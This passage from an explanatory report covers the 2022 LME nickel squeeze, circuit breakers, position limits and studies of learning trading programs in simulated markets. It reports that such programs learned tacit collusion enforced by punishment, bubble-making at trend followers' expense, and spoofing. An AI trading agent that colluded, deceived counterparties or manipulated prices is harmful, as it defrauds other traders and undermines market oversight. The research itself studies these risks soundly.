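| Period | Short positions closed | Price change | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 4,500 contracts | +7.4% | $33 |
| March 7, before 7:00 | 1,300 | +20.9% | $136 |
| March 7, after 7:00 | 10,200 | +39.7% | $148 |
| March 8 | 1,400 | +60.0% | $433 |

The 1,400 contracts that short sellers closed on March 8 were about 13 percent of a normal day's volume. Even if we assume daily volatility of 5 percent, the square-root law predicts that an order of that size would raise the price by less than 2 percent. The law describes markets in which new sellers refill the order book, but on March 8 traders were offering an average of only 19 contracts within 1 percent of the best bid.

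This was a different kind of squeeze from Ferruzzi's. A corner raises the price of goods for immediate delivery above the price for later delivery, but here the three-month contract became much more expensive than the contract for delivery in two days. The shorts lacked cash and willing sellers, and few of them needed metal that week. On Monday evening, the exchange capped the extra price for immediate delivery, which would have helped against a corner but did nothing about this squeeze.

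### The price bands

The exchange had two automatic controls. One limited the price difference between consecutive trades, and the other, called the static band, limited how far the price could move in an hour. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2025), in which the British markets regulator fined the exchange £9.2 million, the staff who ran these controls saw them mainly as protection against typing errors and faulty programs. When the bands blocked trades that people meant to make, the staff widened them or switched them off.

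The static band blocked trades for the first time at about 1:47 a.m. on Monday, and within about half an hour the Hong Kong staff had widened it from $2,350 to $6,000. They asked London whether to consider a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading or bounds the price after a large move, and were told "we don't do a circuit breaker at the LME I believe". That afternoon an exchange committee rejected a price limit, partly because it feared blocking a genuine price change. Nobody told the Hong Kong staff that managers were worried, or asked them to call if nickel kept rising. A board member saw the price on his phone when he woke at about 5:30 on Tuesday.

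Switching off the price bands made Tuesday morning's final spike possible. Even at the wider setting of $6,000 an hour, the price could have risen from $60,000 at 4:49 to only about $68,000 by 6:08. But Monday's 69 percent rise averaged $1,140 an hour, less than half of the original, narrower limit. The bands could interrupt bursts of buying, but a steady climb of the same size would have stayed within the limit. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) quotes the exchange's defense that the regulator never found that price bands could have prevented the disorder. That defense is weak for Tuesday morning, though fair for Monday.

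### Who paid for the cancelled trades

At Tuesday's prices, brokers would have owed another $19.7 billion in margin at 9:00 a.m. The exchange expected several to default, so it suspended trading, and at 12:05 p.m. it cancelled every trade made since midnight. Nickel did not trade again in London until March 16.

The cancellation transferred money from people who had sold at high prices to people who had bought. The hedge fund Elliott and Jane Street both sued, and they estimated their lost profits at $456 million and $15 million respectively. The High Court judgment, *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023), sets out the rule the exchange relied on, which lets it cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate". The exchange won on every ground. *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* (Tobin and Onstad) reports that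 an appeal judge called the price movement "a once in a generation event". The London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review* page records that the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025 and that three other groups of claimants then gave up.

The courts ruled on whether the exchange had the power to cancel trades, not on whether cancelling them was wise. A short seller who bought at $46,000 on Monday afternoon had to bear the loss, while one who bought at $100,000 on Tuesday had the trade cancelled. Traders who expect an exchange to cancel their most profitable sales also have less reason to sell during the next price spike, and selling is what ends a spike. The exchange's best argument for cancelling is that broker defaults would otherwise have spread losses to clients who had never traded nickel.

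### Trading against someone who has to close

Tsingshan's size became a weakness because its rivals could predict its next trade. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models a richer trader who profits by making the price overshoot when others are forced to sell. The same reasoning applies to a short seller who is forced to buy.

Suppose a metal costs $100 a tonne, and each tonne bought raises the price by $1 while each tonne sold lowers it by $1. A short seller has to buy ten tonnes. If no one else traded, it would push the price to $110 and pay $1,050 in total. Now suppose a predator buys five tonnes while the short seller buys its first five.

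| Stage | Short seller | Predator | Price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 5 | Buys 5 | $100 to $110 | $105.00 |
| 2 | Buys 5 | Waits | $110 to $115 | $112.50 |
| 3 | Finished | Sells 5 | $115 to $110 | $112.50 |

The predator makes $37.50, and the short seller pays $37.50 more than it would have paid alone. Purchases and sales move the price equally in this example, so the predator would earn nothing from the same round trip if nobody else had to trade.

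The predator may also start the crisis. If the short seller's lenders will force it to buy once the price reaches $105, the predator can push the price there by buying five tonnes at an average of $102.50. The short seller's forced buying then raises the price from $105 to $115, and the predator sells for a profit of $50. The overshoot is smaller with more predators, because they compete to sell first, so a single well-funded predator is the most dangerous to a trader in trouble.

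Home (2023) describes the nickel clash as one between four big shorts and a single financial player on the other side. That trader had no significant nickel position until shortly after 6:00 a.m. on Monday, then bought more than 2,000 contracts by the close, worth about $600 million at the closing price and equal to 13 percent of the day's net buying. The purchases fit the first stage of the model, but also fit a bet on sanctions against Russia. The London Metal Exchange's review did not assess whether any trading was suspicious. The banks that bought to protect themselves from their own clients had the same effect on the price, without any plan to exploit those clients.

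Tsingshan lacked the capital to be a dominant trader. A short seller who can pay every margin call can wait for the price to fall, and rivals who buy against such a trader risk being left with metal they bought at high prices. Tsingshan's banks gave it time in mid-March by agreeing not to demand more margin while it reduced its position.

### Reforms since 2022

The LME now limits the daily price change in nickel to 15 percent. At that rate, the rise from Friday's last price to the peak would have taken nine trading days. Since 2022 brokers have had to report large private positions to the exchange every week. The big short positions had existed for months, so weekly reports would have revealed them well before March, though they would be too slow to follow a two-day squeeze. The exchange also improved its live monitoring and reopened nickel trading in Asian hours in March 2023.

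The legal position limits took longer to change. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority adopted rules that make exchanges responsible for setting position limits on the most important commodity contracts and require them to consider risks from private positions. The rules, which were due to take effect in July 2026, address the exchange's limited view of private positions more directly than the price limit does, provided that the exchange sets position limits far below 80,200 contracts.

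### What circuit breakers do

American markets use circuit breakers of several kinds. Their rules for stocks and stock index futures are roughly as follows:

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands on single stocks | A move of 5% from the average price of the last five minutes for large stocks, or 10% for most others | Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes |
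| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, from the previous close | All stock trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Market-wide closure | The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| Index futures limits | The same falls during the day, or a 7% move either way overnight | Trading stops, or continues only within the limit |
| Short futures pauses | A very fast move, or a likely chain of stop orders | Trading stops for seconds |

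The bands are wider for stocks priced at $3 or less, and for many stocks they double near the close. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987 and single-stock bands after the flash crash of 2010. During the flash crash, a five-second pause helped steady the E-mini. Market-wide halts are rare, with one in 1997 and four in March 2020.

A halt is useful when people who want to trade can't do so quickly enough. The London Metal Exchange's nickel review concluded that longer halts would have helped most. They would have given banks time to get cash from parent companies abroad, short sellers time to arrange loans, and investors who thought $50,000 was absurd time to get permission to sell. A few traders interviewed for the review thought halts could have prevented the squeeze, while others thought the price would have risen just as far, but more slowly.

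### Racing to get out before a halt

Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed that the prospect of a halt can also cause the price move the halt is meant to stop. Large traders normally spread their orders over time, but a trader who fears being locked out will trade sooner.

Suppose a fund has to sell 20,000 shares and loses one cent a share for every thousand it sells at once. Selling two batches of 10,000 costs $2,000 in total, while selling everything at once costs $4,000. But if a halt prevented the second sale, the fund would expect to lose $10,000 on the remaining shares. So selling everything at once is cheaper if the chance of a halt is above 22 percent. If many funds do this, their sales push the price toward the limit that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

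Subrahmanyam also considered two linked markets and found that a halt in one can send traders to the other, as may have happened with nickel. Shanghai's exchange halted its nickel contract early on March 8 after a 15 percent rise, and the contract was still halted at 4:42 a.m. London time. By then the LME price had climbed from about $50,000 to almost $60,000. Traders who could not buy in Shanghai had a reason to buy in London, although the available records do not show how many did.

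In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, optimistic investors borrow to buy stocks from pessimistic ones. Borrowers can't reduce their holdings during a halt if the news gets worse, so they sell to the pessimists and pay off their debts before it starts. A circuit breaker therefore lowers prices, makes them more volatile and, as the market nears the threshold, makes a halt more likely, which is known as the magnet effect.

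In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 percent fall in its main stock index and a closure for the day after a 7 percent fall. The index hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days. The second time, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators abandoned the system that night. Prices might have fallen anyway, since investors were already worried about the economy and the currency. But with only two percentage points between the thresholds, anyone still holding shares when trading resumed had good reason to sell quickly. The American thresholds are six or seven points apart, and an industry working group that studied the four American halts of March 2020 judged that they had calmed the market. Neither episode shows what would have happened without a circuit breaker, so the size of the magnet effect remains uncertain.

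### Large traders and China's daily limits

A large trader can also exploit a price limit. *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao, He, Jiang and Xiong, 2019) uses account-level trading records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. At the time of the study, most Chinese stocks could rise or fall by at most 10 percent a day.

Large investors tended to buy a stock on the day it hit its upper limit and sell it the next day. Chinese rules do not let investors resell shares on the day they buy them, so this was their first chance to sell. A stock that stops at its limit of a 10 percent gain attracts attention, and other investors may think it would have risen further without the limit. A large trader can help push a stock from an 8 percent gain up to the limit, then sell to the investors this attracts the next morning.

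Someone with good information about a company would also buy a rising stock, so the study examined later prices to tell the explanations apart. The more large investors had bought on the day of the limit, the more the price fell back in the long run, which suggests that they had helped to make the stock overpriced. The study also compared companies before and after the exchange placed them in a special category for troubled firms, where the daily limit is 5 percent instead of 10. This helps to separate the effect of the limit from that of a large price rise, though not perfectly, since entering the category may also change who trades a company's shares.

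The LME's new limit could create a similar opportunity. If nickel closes up 15 percent, everyone will know that some shorts still have to buy the next morning.

### Which traders would a halt have stopped?

Most of the dominant traders in the earlier cases would not have set off a circuit breaker. Ferruzzi accumulated its soybeans over months, and Pirrong estimates that it raised prices by 5 to 10 percent in all. Salomon's squeeze changed the price of Treasury notes by a fraction of a percent. Coscia's false orders moved copper by a few hundredths of a percent at a time. The Bank Nifty index rose about 1.3 percent in the first eight minutes of trading on January 17, 2024, when Jane Street was buying heavily.

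Silver moved much further, from about $9 to $34.45 in the last five months of 1979, but that averages only 1.3 percent per trading day. A band that follows the average price of the last five minutes would move up with the market. Even a fixed daily limit does little against a patient buyer, since a price that rises 4 percent a day doubles in 18 trading days.

Halts could have made more difference in the sudden episodes. In Volkswagen shares, a pause on the Monday would have given short sellers time to find collateral, but only Porsche could have relieved the shortage of shares. A price limit can also conceal losses, as Comex's $1 limit did in silver. A halt generally helps when there are traders willing to take the other side but they need time to enter the market. It does not help against a trader who controls the supply, because buyers still have nobody else to buy from when trading resumes.

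### A kill switch for AI traders

The Bank of England is considering whether AI trading needs its own safeguards, including circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would restrict or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Seers, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the question in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, but made no detailed proposal (Breeden, 2026). She was concerned that AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, might all respond to a shock in the same way and make it worse.

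The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that trading firms so far use such systems mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work, but may rely on them more directly if they begin to outperform older models. To study the danger in advance, the Bank is helping to build a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios.

A market-wide switch suits the danger Breeden describes, since many programs selling at once would cause a sudden fall. It would be much less useful against a single AI-run dominant trader, which could build a position as slowly as Ferruzzi did. Programs might also strengthen the magnet effect. An agent that has learned from past data how prices behave near a threshold could start selling earlier than a person would, and if many agents learned the same pattern, the switch would give them another reason to act alike.

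Officials also have to be willing to halt trading. The LME could have suspended nickel at any time on March 7, and its managers spent much of the day discussing whether to do so. They hesitated because they couldn't tell a disorderly market from a genuine change in price. With AI traders, officials would face the same uncertainty and might have only minutes to resolve it. An automatic trigger avoids the delay, but the nickel price bands were also automatic, and staff turned them off because they were blocking trades.

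A narrower switch would stop one firm's programs and leave everyone else free to trade. European rules already require firms that use trading algorithms to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Cancelling orders would stop a program from buying more, but the firm would still own what the program had bought. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital built up unwanted positions of several billion dollars in 45 minutes. Knight still held them after it switched the software off. It had to sell them at a discount and lost more than $460 million in all. If a regulator publicly shut down an AI trader with a position as large as Tsingshan's, every other trader would know that someone had to close that position.

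## Learning algorithms in simulated markets

Michael Coscia had to notice that lopsided order books attract trading, then get a programmer to write software to exploit this pattern. Reinforcement learning could make both steps unnecessary. It trains a program by trial and reward without specifying a strategy, so a program rewarded for trading profits may learn to influence prices even if nobody intended it to. Researchers have tested this mainly in simulated markets, often with a simple method called Q-learning.

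### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action it can take. Each entry estimates the profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. The program repeats three steps:

1. It looks up its current situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks an action at random, in case another one works better.
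2. It receives a profit or loss and sees what situation comes next.
3. It adjusts the entry for the action it has just tried, using this formula:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profits. Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95, the old estimate was 100, the action earned 3, and the best estimate in the next situation is also 100. The new experience is worth 3 + 0.95 × 100 = 98, so the estimate falls to 99.98.

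Random choices are frequent at first and become rarer over time. Because the formula includes the next situation, the program can learn to accept a smaller profit now in return for larger ones later.

### Two programs that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), two Q-learning programs trade in a version of Kyle's market, with a new asset that lasts only one round. Both programs know what the asset will pay, but they cannot see each other's orders or exchange messages. A noise trader places random orders, and another group of investors ignores news and buys whenever the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price using data from the last 10,000 rounds.

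Each program chooses among 15 order sizes based on the asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. These inputs can combine in 3,100 ways, and pairing each combination with each order size gives a table of 46,500 entries. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued every run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

The earlier example of a stock worth $2 more than its price shows what two informed traders could gain by cooperating. If every thousand shares bought moves the price by one cent, the possibilities are:

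| | A buys | B buys | A's profit | B's profit | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 66,700 | 66,700 | $44,400 | $44,400 | $1.33 |
| Both hold back | 50,000 | 50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1.00 |
| A cheats | 75,000 | 50,000 | $56,250 | $37,500 | $1.25 |

By holding back, each trader earns 12.5 percent more at the expense of the people on the other side of their trades. The price also becomes less accurate, because it moves only half the way to the true value instead of two thirds. Cheating once earns A an extra $6,250. But if B responds by competing, A loses about $5,600 in each round of competition, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

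When there was little noise, the programs earned about 10 percent more than competing traders would have. That gain was roughly three quarters of what a perfect cartel could have achieved. The programs had learned to punish cheating, as a test with an unexpected extra order showed. The order moved the price against the programs, as a cheating rival would. An extra order equal to 0.25 percent of a program's usual order had no effect on later trading. After extra orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent, both programs traded more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount whatever the order's size, and they were still somewhat aggressive a round later.

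In another test, the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs. The extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that it depended on punishment.

The programs learn this behavior by trial and error, without needing to understand it. At first, large orders look best because the rival is trading at random. Once both programs place large orders, these become less profitable. Occasional experiments then show that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. Both programs switch to small orders after such moves, which keeps later price moves moderate. After a large price move, large orders still have the higher estimated profit, so the programs return to them. This return works as a punishment, although it results only from the estimates stored in the programs' two tables.

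### Holding back by mistake

More noise makes this kind of punishment harder to learn, because a program can infer less from a price move about what the other program did. But when noise was very high, the programs again traded cautiously and earned more than competing traders would, for a different reason.

If a program places a large buy order while noise traders are also buying, the price jumps and the program loses heavily. It then lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops placing them, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. If the noise traders had been selling, the program would have made an unusually large profit and overestimated the profit from large orders. But it would then have kept placing them, and ordinary results would have corrected the estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and both programs end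 up preferring small orders.

Dou and colleagues call the punishment "artificial intelligence" and the mistake "artificial stupidity". Collusion is weakest at intermediate levels of noise, where neither sustains it well. Goldstein writes in a later summary, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, that collusion does not arise at these levels, but the original paper reports some extra profit at every noise level.

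In markets like Kyle's, the mistake may matter more than the punishment. Informed and noise orders are equally large in Kyle's single-round model, but in the high-noise experiment the noise trader's orders were typically less than half as large as the programs' combined orders. The researchers also tested a market closer to Kyle's, with few of the investors who ignore news. The programs still held back by mistake there, but they never learned to punish each other, however little noise there was.

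In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while by the Wharton paper's own account there was none. His objection to the word is reasonable, especially for the programs that held back by mistake, but the choice of word doesn't change how much other traders lose.

### Bubbles for trend followers

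The programs in these experiments react to past results. Other programs also plan, by forecasting how a trade now will change later opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), another project with Goldstein and Ji, puts a few planning programs in a market with trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, and arbitrageurs, who have limited capacity to trade against mispricing.

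The programs learned to create bubbles. In Goldstein's example, an asset's value rises and the programs buy until its price is well above the new value. Trend followers join in, and the programs sell as the price falls back to that value.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows where the profit comes from. An asset is worth $100, no news arrives, and each lot bought or sold moves the price by $1.

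| Stage | Price | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Two programs buy five lots each | $100 to $110 | $105 |
| Trend followers buy ten lots | $110 to $120 | $115 |
| The programs sell their ten lots | $120 to $110 | $115 |
| Trend followers sell their ten lots | $110 to $100 | $105 |

The programs make $100 between them and the trend followers lose $100. As in the earlier example of predatory trading, their profit depends entirely on how other people trade.

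Such a scheme is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price reaches $120, each program can gain by selling first. If one sells all five lots before the other starts, it makes $62.50 and leaves the other with $37.50. Punishing a program for refusing to help create a bubble is also hard, because without a large bubble there is little profit to take away. The planning programs overcame both problems by learning a more complicated version of the price-based punishment, again without communicating.

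They settled on this strategy when trend following was strong. In a real market, trend followers who kept losing this way might run out of money or change their strategy. But the result is not peculiar to one method of planning. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite an earlier simulation, by Mizuta (2020), in which a different kind of learning program also learned to push up a price and sell to trend followers.

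### Searching for profitable round trips

A single program might also profit from round trips when permanent price impact is not proportional to trade size. Tsaknaki and colleagues built a market where doubling a trade raises its permanent impact by only about 7 percent. Their program had to finish with no shares after 21 trades, and its only inputs were the price, the time and the number of shares it held. After 500 practice runs, it bought in each of the first 20 trades and sold everything in the last. Huberman and Stanzl had already found this strategy for such a market.

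The researchers compared the program with a conventional method that already had the right formula for price impact, but had to estimate the numbers in it from past orders. Average profits, in the model's own units, were:

| Volatility | Learning program, 500 practice runs | Estimated formula, 500 past orders | Estimated formula, 5,000 past orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| Intermediate | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
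| High | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

At high volatility, the program's profit was too small to distinguish from zero. At low volatility, the conventional method did better than the program, but only with ten times as much data. With 500 orders, the conventional method did far worse than the program at every volatility level because its estimates were inaccurate. Even at low volatility, the program earned only about a fifth of what the researchers' best strategy earned with full knowledge of the market.

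The researchers derived the highest volatility from Microsoft's share price in 2018, which suggests that random price movements would hide such opportunities in a real market. The opportunities may be easier to find than this suggests, because the researchers exaggerated the noise by applying the volatility of a whole order to each of its 21 trades.

More seriously, the setup steered the program toward this strategy. The reward formula favored buying at each step, and the rules forced the program to sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign of the price term in the reward, the program sold first. They did not test the program in a market with linear impact, where the same behavior would lose money. The experiment therefore shows that a program can arrive at a profitable manipulation with little data, but it does not clearly show that the program learned to exploit the shape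 of the price impact.

### Learning to spoof

Learning programs can also learn to spoof. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang that gave a program a choice between honest trading and manipulative actions such as spoofing. The program did not have to invent spoofing, but it learned when each option was more profitable, depending on trading costs, penalties and how easy it was to trade. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) presents a case study of spoofing that emerges among several interacting trading agents.

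A trading program can learn to spoof without having a concept of deception. If other traders react to displayed orders, a program that can place and cancel orders will sometimes earn more after displaying a large one. A reward based only on profit will reinforce that behavior like any other profitable behavior.

### When several programs amount to one trader

One firm may use several programs as a single dominant trader. In the first experiments by Dou and colleagues, two programs traded almost as if each were half of one large trader, even though they had no common controller. Each could infer enough about the other's behavior from past prices to do this, but they did not need that information when both limited their trading by mistake.

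Copies of the same AI model may act alike even if they have never traded against each other. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a market can work well with naive traders as long as their errors are independent. Programs that run on the same model or learned from similar data may make the same errors at the same time.

Suppose 100 firms use the same model, and it leads each of them to buy 0.1 percent of a day's volume in the same stock. By the square-root law, using the higher figure for Apple shares, one such order would move the price by about 2 percent of the day's volatility. Together, the orders would make up 10 percent of volume and move the price by about 22 percent of the day's volatility. As the Tokyo study suggests, the market would probably respond much as it would to one large buyer, even though each firm's own position would look small.

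Copies of an AI trader can act alike and still compete with each other. The informed traders in Kyle's model are identical, but they compete because each one treats the others' orders as fixed. Copies would earn a cartel's profit only if they all limited their trading, which they might do because of a shared bias or because each one takes into account that the others will make the same choice. Otherwise, 100 copies that buy at once raise the price for each other, and a rival who can run the same model could predict their orders and buy first.

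### From simulations to real markets

In experiments with people, researchers worry about external validity, or whether behavior in the laboratory carries over to the outside world. Goldstein argues that this is unlikely to be a concern with AI agents, because they "do not know the difference between the two." This is a good reason to expect a program to act the same way given the same prices, but it does not show that a real market would produce those prices.

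The simulated markets of Dou and colleagues are more stable than real ones. The asset's value and the amount of noise trading follow the same distributions in every round, and each program faces the same opponent throughout. Real firms replace their programs, and the amount of noise trading changes from hour to hour. A program in a real market might therefore have to start learning again before it had settled on a strategy.

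Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round per second during normal trading hours, that would take between about three years and about 8,500 years. Firms can train programs in simulated markets first, as Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. But programs from different firms would then have trained against simulated opponents instead of each other, so they might not cooperate when they traded against each other.

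*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports that, in Frick (2026), a newer learning method reached above-competitive prices much faster than Q-learning does. That study concerned programs that set the prices of goods, where no market maker learns from their orders.

Short training can also leave prices above the competitive level. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026) summarizes a study in which Colliard, Foucault and Lovo simulated AI market makers. After about a million trades, the programs sometimes charged almost twice the competitive price because they had stopped experimenting too soon. They might have needed billions of trades to learn to compete. Their prices moved closer to the competitive level when the researchers added more programs.

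The biggest omission from the two-program experiments is other informed traders. In the example where two traders hold back and buy 50,000 shares each, a third informed trader would do best by also buying 50,000. Each would then make $25,000, the same as if all three competed, so the first two would gain nothing by holding back. Dou and colleagues also found less collusion with more programs, so their results apply best where only a few firms have the same information.

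In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026), programs learned to trade on past cryptocurrency prices. One program represented a manipulator and received a bonus for trading more. But each program trained separately, and its trades did not affect the price. The experiment can therefore show which price patterns a program responds to, but not whether it could manipulate a market.

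The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that Assad and colleagues (2023) studied the spread of pricing algorithms there and found that profit margins rose gradually over a couple of years. This suggests that learning algorithms can weaken competition outside a simulation. But petrol station operators can see their competitors' prices directly, whereas traders on an anonymous exchange have to infer what their rivals are doing from noisy prices.

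### AI systems trading real money

Trading firms have used algorithms for decades, but much less is known about programs that learn their own strategies. Dou and colleagues write that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI and that some online platforms have deployed trading bots that use reinforcement learning. The SEC has also approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. That order type executes other people's trades, so it provides little evidence about whether a learning program can outperform other traders.

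The investment strategist Joachim Klement wrote in *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (November 2026) that AI-driven investing did not yet account for a major share of market activity. Goldstein says researchers have no data showing which traders use which algorithms. Even if learning programs were already colluding or making exceptional profits, outsiders would have trouble attributing the results to them.

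In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 held a public contest in which it gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. When the contest ended less than three weeks later, two models had made money and four had lost 30 percent or more. These results are limited evidence, because the contest was too short to separate skill from luck and AI companies have since released much stronger models. A firm with a highly profitable system would also have good reason to keep it out of public contests.

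It can take a long time to show that a trader has a lasting advantage over the market. A trader who beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with that margin typically varying by 15 points from year to year, needs about 36 years of results to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Traders with larger or steadier profits need less time. Renaissance's Medallion fund earned so much over three decades that luck is an implausible explanation, but human researchers designed and revised its trading programs.

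## Which market designs resist a single trader

A learning program would search for the kinds of gaps that human traders have already found. The table lists those gaps for the main cases since 1979, along with the answers to the other four questions. The last case is Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange that one trader emptied in 2022.

| Case | Advantage | Who lost | Rule or gap | How people noticed | What ended it |
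|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts, silver, 1979–80 | Wealth and easy credit | Short sellers, then the Hunts | No position limits until late in the rise | Regulators saw heavy buying | Trading restrictions, new supply, lack of credit |
| Ferruzzi, soybeans, 1989 | Most of the deliverable soybeans and a huge futures position | Short sellers, many of them hedgers | Hedgers were exempt from limits | Regulators monitored large positions | The exchange ordered it to sell |
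| Salomon, Treasury notes, 1991 | Control of 85% of an issue | Dealers who had sold short | The 35% limit applied to each bidder separately | Dealers complained | It faded after two months |
| Porsche, Volkswagen shares, 2008 | Shares and options covering 74% of the votes | Hedge funds that had sold short | Cash-settled options could stay secret | Porsche announced its position | Porsche released some shares |
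| Spoofers, 2008 onward | Insight into how others read the order book | Traders who reacted to false orders | Exchanges display orders that traders can cancel | Often, other traders complained | Prosecution |
| Jane Street, Indian options, 2023–25 (alleged) | Size in a small share market beneath a huge options market | Options traders on the other side | Limits counted contracts, not exposure | The press reported on a lawsuit | The regulator's order |
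| Nickel, 2022 | Knowledge that large shorts had to buy | Short sellers, and sellers whose trades the exchange cancelled | The exchange couldn't see private positions | Press reports, then the price | The exchange suspended trading |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | Ability to move a thinly traded token | Depositors | Loans depended on the token's latest price | The deposits were gone | There was nothing left to borrow |

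### Position limits

A position limit caps how much one trader may hold. In the invented soybean example, a limit of 30 million bushels would reduce the profit on a corner from $5 million to $1.25 million, and a limit of 20 million would eliminate that profit.

The right limit changes with the harvest, but Pirrong points out that regulators tend to leave limits unchanged for long periods. Suppose a drought adds $1 to the cost of bringing each bushel to Chicago. Without a corner, the city would take in only 5 million bushels, at $7.50 each. A trader holding the permitted 20 million could demand delivery of 7.5 million, charge the other shorts $7.75 a bushel and make $1.25 million more than by settling at $7.50. Regulators would have to lower the limit to 10 million to prevent this, and after a good harvest that limit would restrict traders who posed no danger.

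Limits also have to exempt hedgers, since futures markets exist largely to let them pass on risk. Ferruzzi built its position under such an exemption. Pirrong writes that large commercial firms, rather than speculators, carried out most of the major corners of recent decades. A commercial firm can use or resell some of the goods it receives, which makes a corner cheaper to run. Exempting hedgers therefore frees many of the traders who most need to be limited.

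In *Cornered*, Pirrong argues that position limits can do more harm than good. In his model, a large speculator sometimes squeezes the market but also takes on much of the hedgers' risk. Halving the speculator's position makes squeezes rarer and milder, but hedgers keep more of their risk, and the market as a whole ends up worse off. This result assumes that the speculator doesn't mind risk at all and that no other large trader can replace it. With several large speculators, a limit on each would probably harm hedgers much less.

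### More places and grades to deliver

An exchange can also make corners harder by letting shorts deliver in more places or deliver more grades. Suppose shorts in the soybean example could also use a second city with the same costs and demand as Chicago. They would split their deliveries, so each additional million bushels would raise the price by five cents instead of ten. A corner would then be profitable only for a trader with contracts for more than 40 million bushels, twice as many as before.

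A new delivery point helps only if goods can reach it cheaply. In 1989, shorts could deliver soybeans in Toledo as well as Chicago, but Ferruzzi owned stocks in both. The CFTC overlooked transport costs in a 1987 wheat case, *Cox & Frey*. It counted wheat in Kansas City as part of the deliverable supply and ruled that the traders could not have inflated the price because their position was smaller than that supply. Pirrong objects that the Kansas City wheat was worth more as exports through the Gulf of Mexico, so shorts could have brought it to Chicago only by outbidding the exporters.

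Buyers give up some certainty under this design because the seller chooses what to deliver and where. The futures price follows the cheapest option, though Pirrong cites his research with Haddock and Kormendi showing that this can make the contract a better hedge. The choice also helps a large short create a glut, since it can send all its deliveries where they will lower the price most.

Electricity is hard to corner for a different reason. A trader who takes delivery has to sell the power immediately, so shorts can buy it and deliver it again. A trader can create a shortage only by controlling power stations and holding back their output.

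### Cash settlement

Replacing delivery with a cash payment doesn't rule out corners, even though shorts no longer need the goods. Pirrong credits Paul with showing why in 1985. If a trader could profit by demanding delivery of a million bushels, it could instead buy a million bushels in the ordinary market. That would raise the reference price by the same amount, and the shorts would have to pay the difference.

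Pirrong argues that cash settlement can make a market easier to manipulate when there are several delivery points. Suppose each additional million bushels demanded raises the price by ten cents in Chicago and by two cents in St. Louis. If a trader demands 6 million additional bushels, the shorts can deliver 1 million in Chicago and 5 million in St. Louis, which raises both prices by ten cents. Under cash settlement against the average of the two prices, the trader can buy all 6 million in Chicago, which raises the Chicago price by 60 cents and the average by 30 cents.

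Kyle disagreed in 2007, writing that Pirrong, like Kumar and Seppi, had analyzed cash settlement in a way that avoids "confronting the equivalence which they all recognize". Pirrong calls this incorrect in his survey but does not reply in detail. In the example, the two settlement methods differ because the shorts choose the city under delivery, while the trader chooses it under cash settlement. Pirrong's case against cash settlement should therefore be strongest for contracts with several delivery points. With only one, the two methods should be about equally vulnerable to a long squeeze.

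Cash settlement protects against a trader with a large short position, who can no longer choose where to create a glut. But it lets traders profit by moving the reference price, as Amaranth did. Where companies report the prices themselves, they can lie. The CFTC collected $445 million between 2004 and 2009 in settlements over false reporting and attempted manipulation in energy markets. Deutsche Bank agreed to pay $2.5 billion over false submissions for LIBOR and similar benchmark interest rates. Regulators responded by replacing reported prices with prices from actual trades where they could. This prevents false reports, but traders can still trade to move the price.

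### Averaging the settlement price

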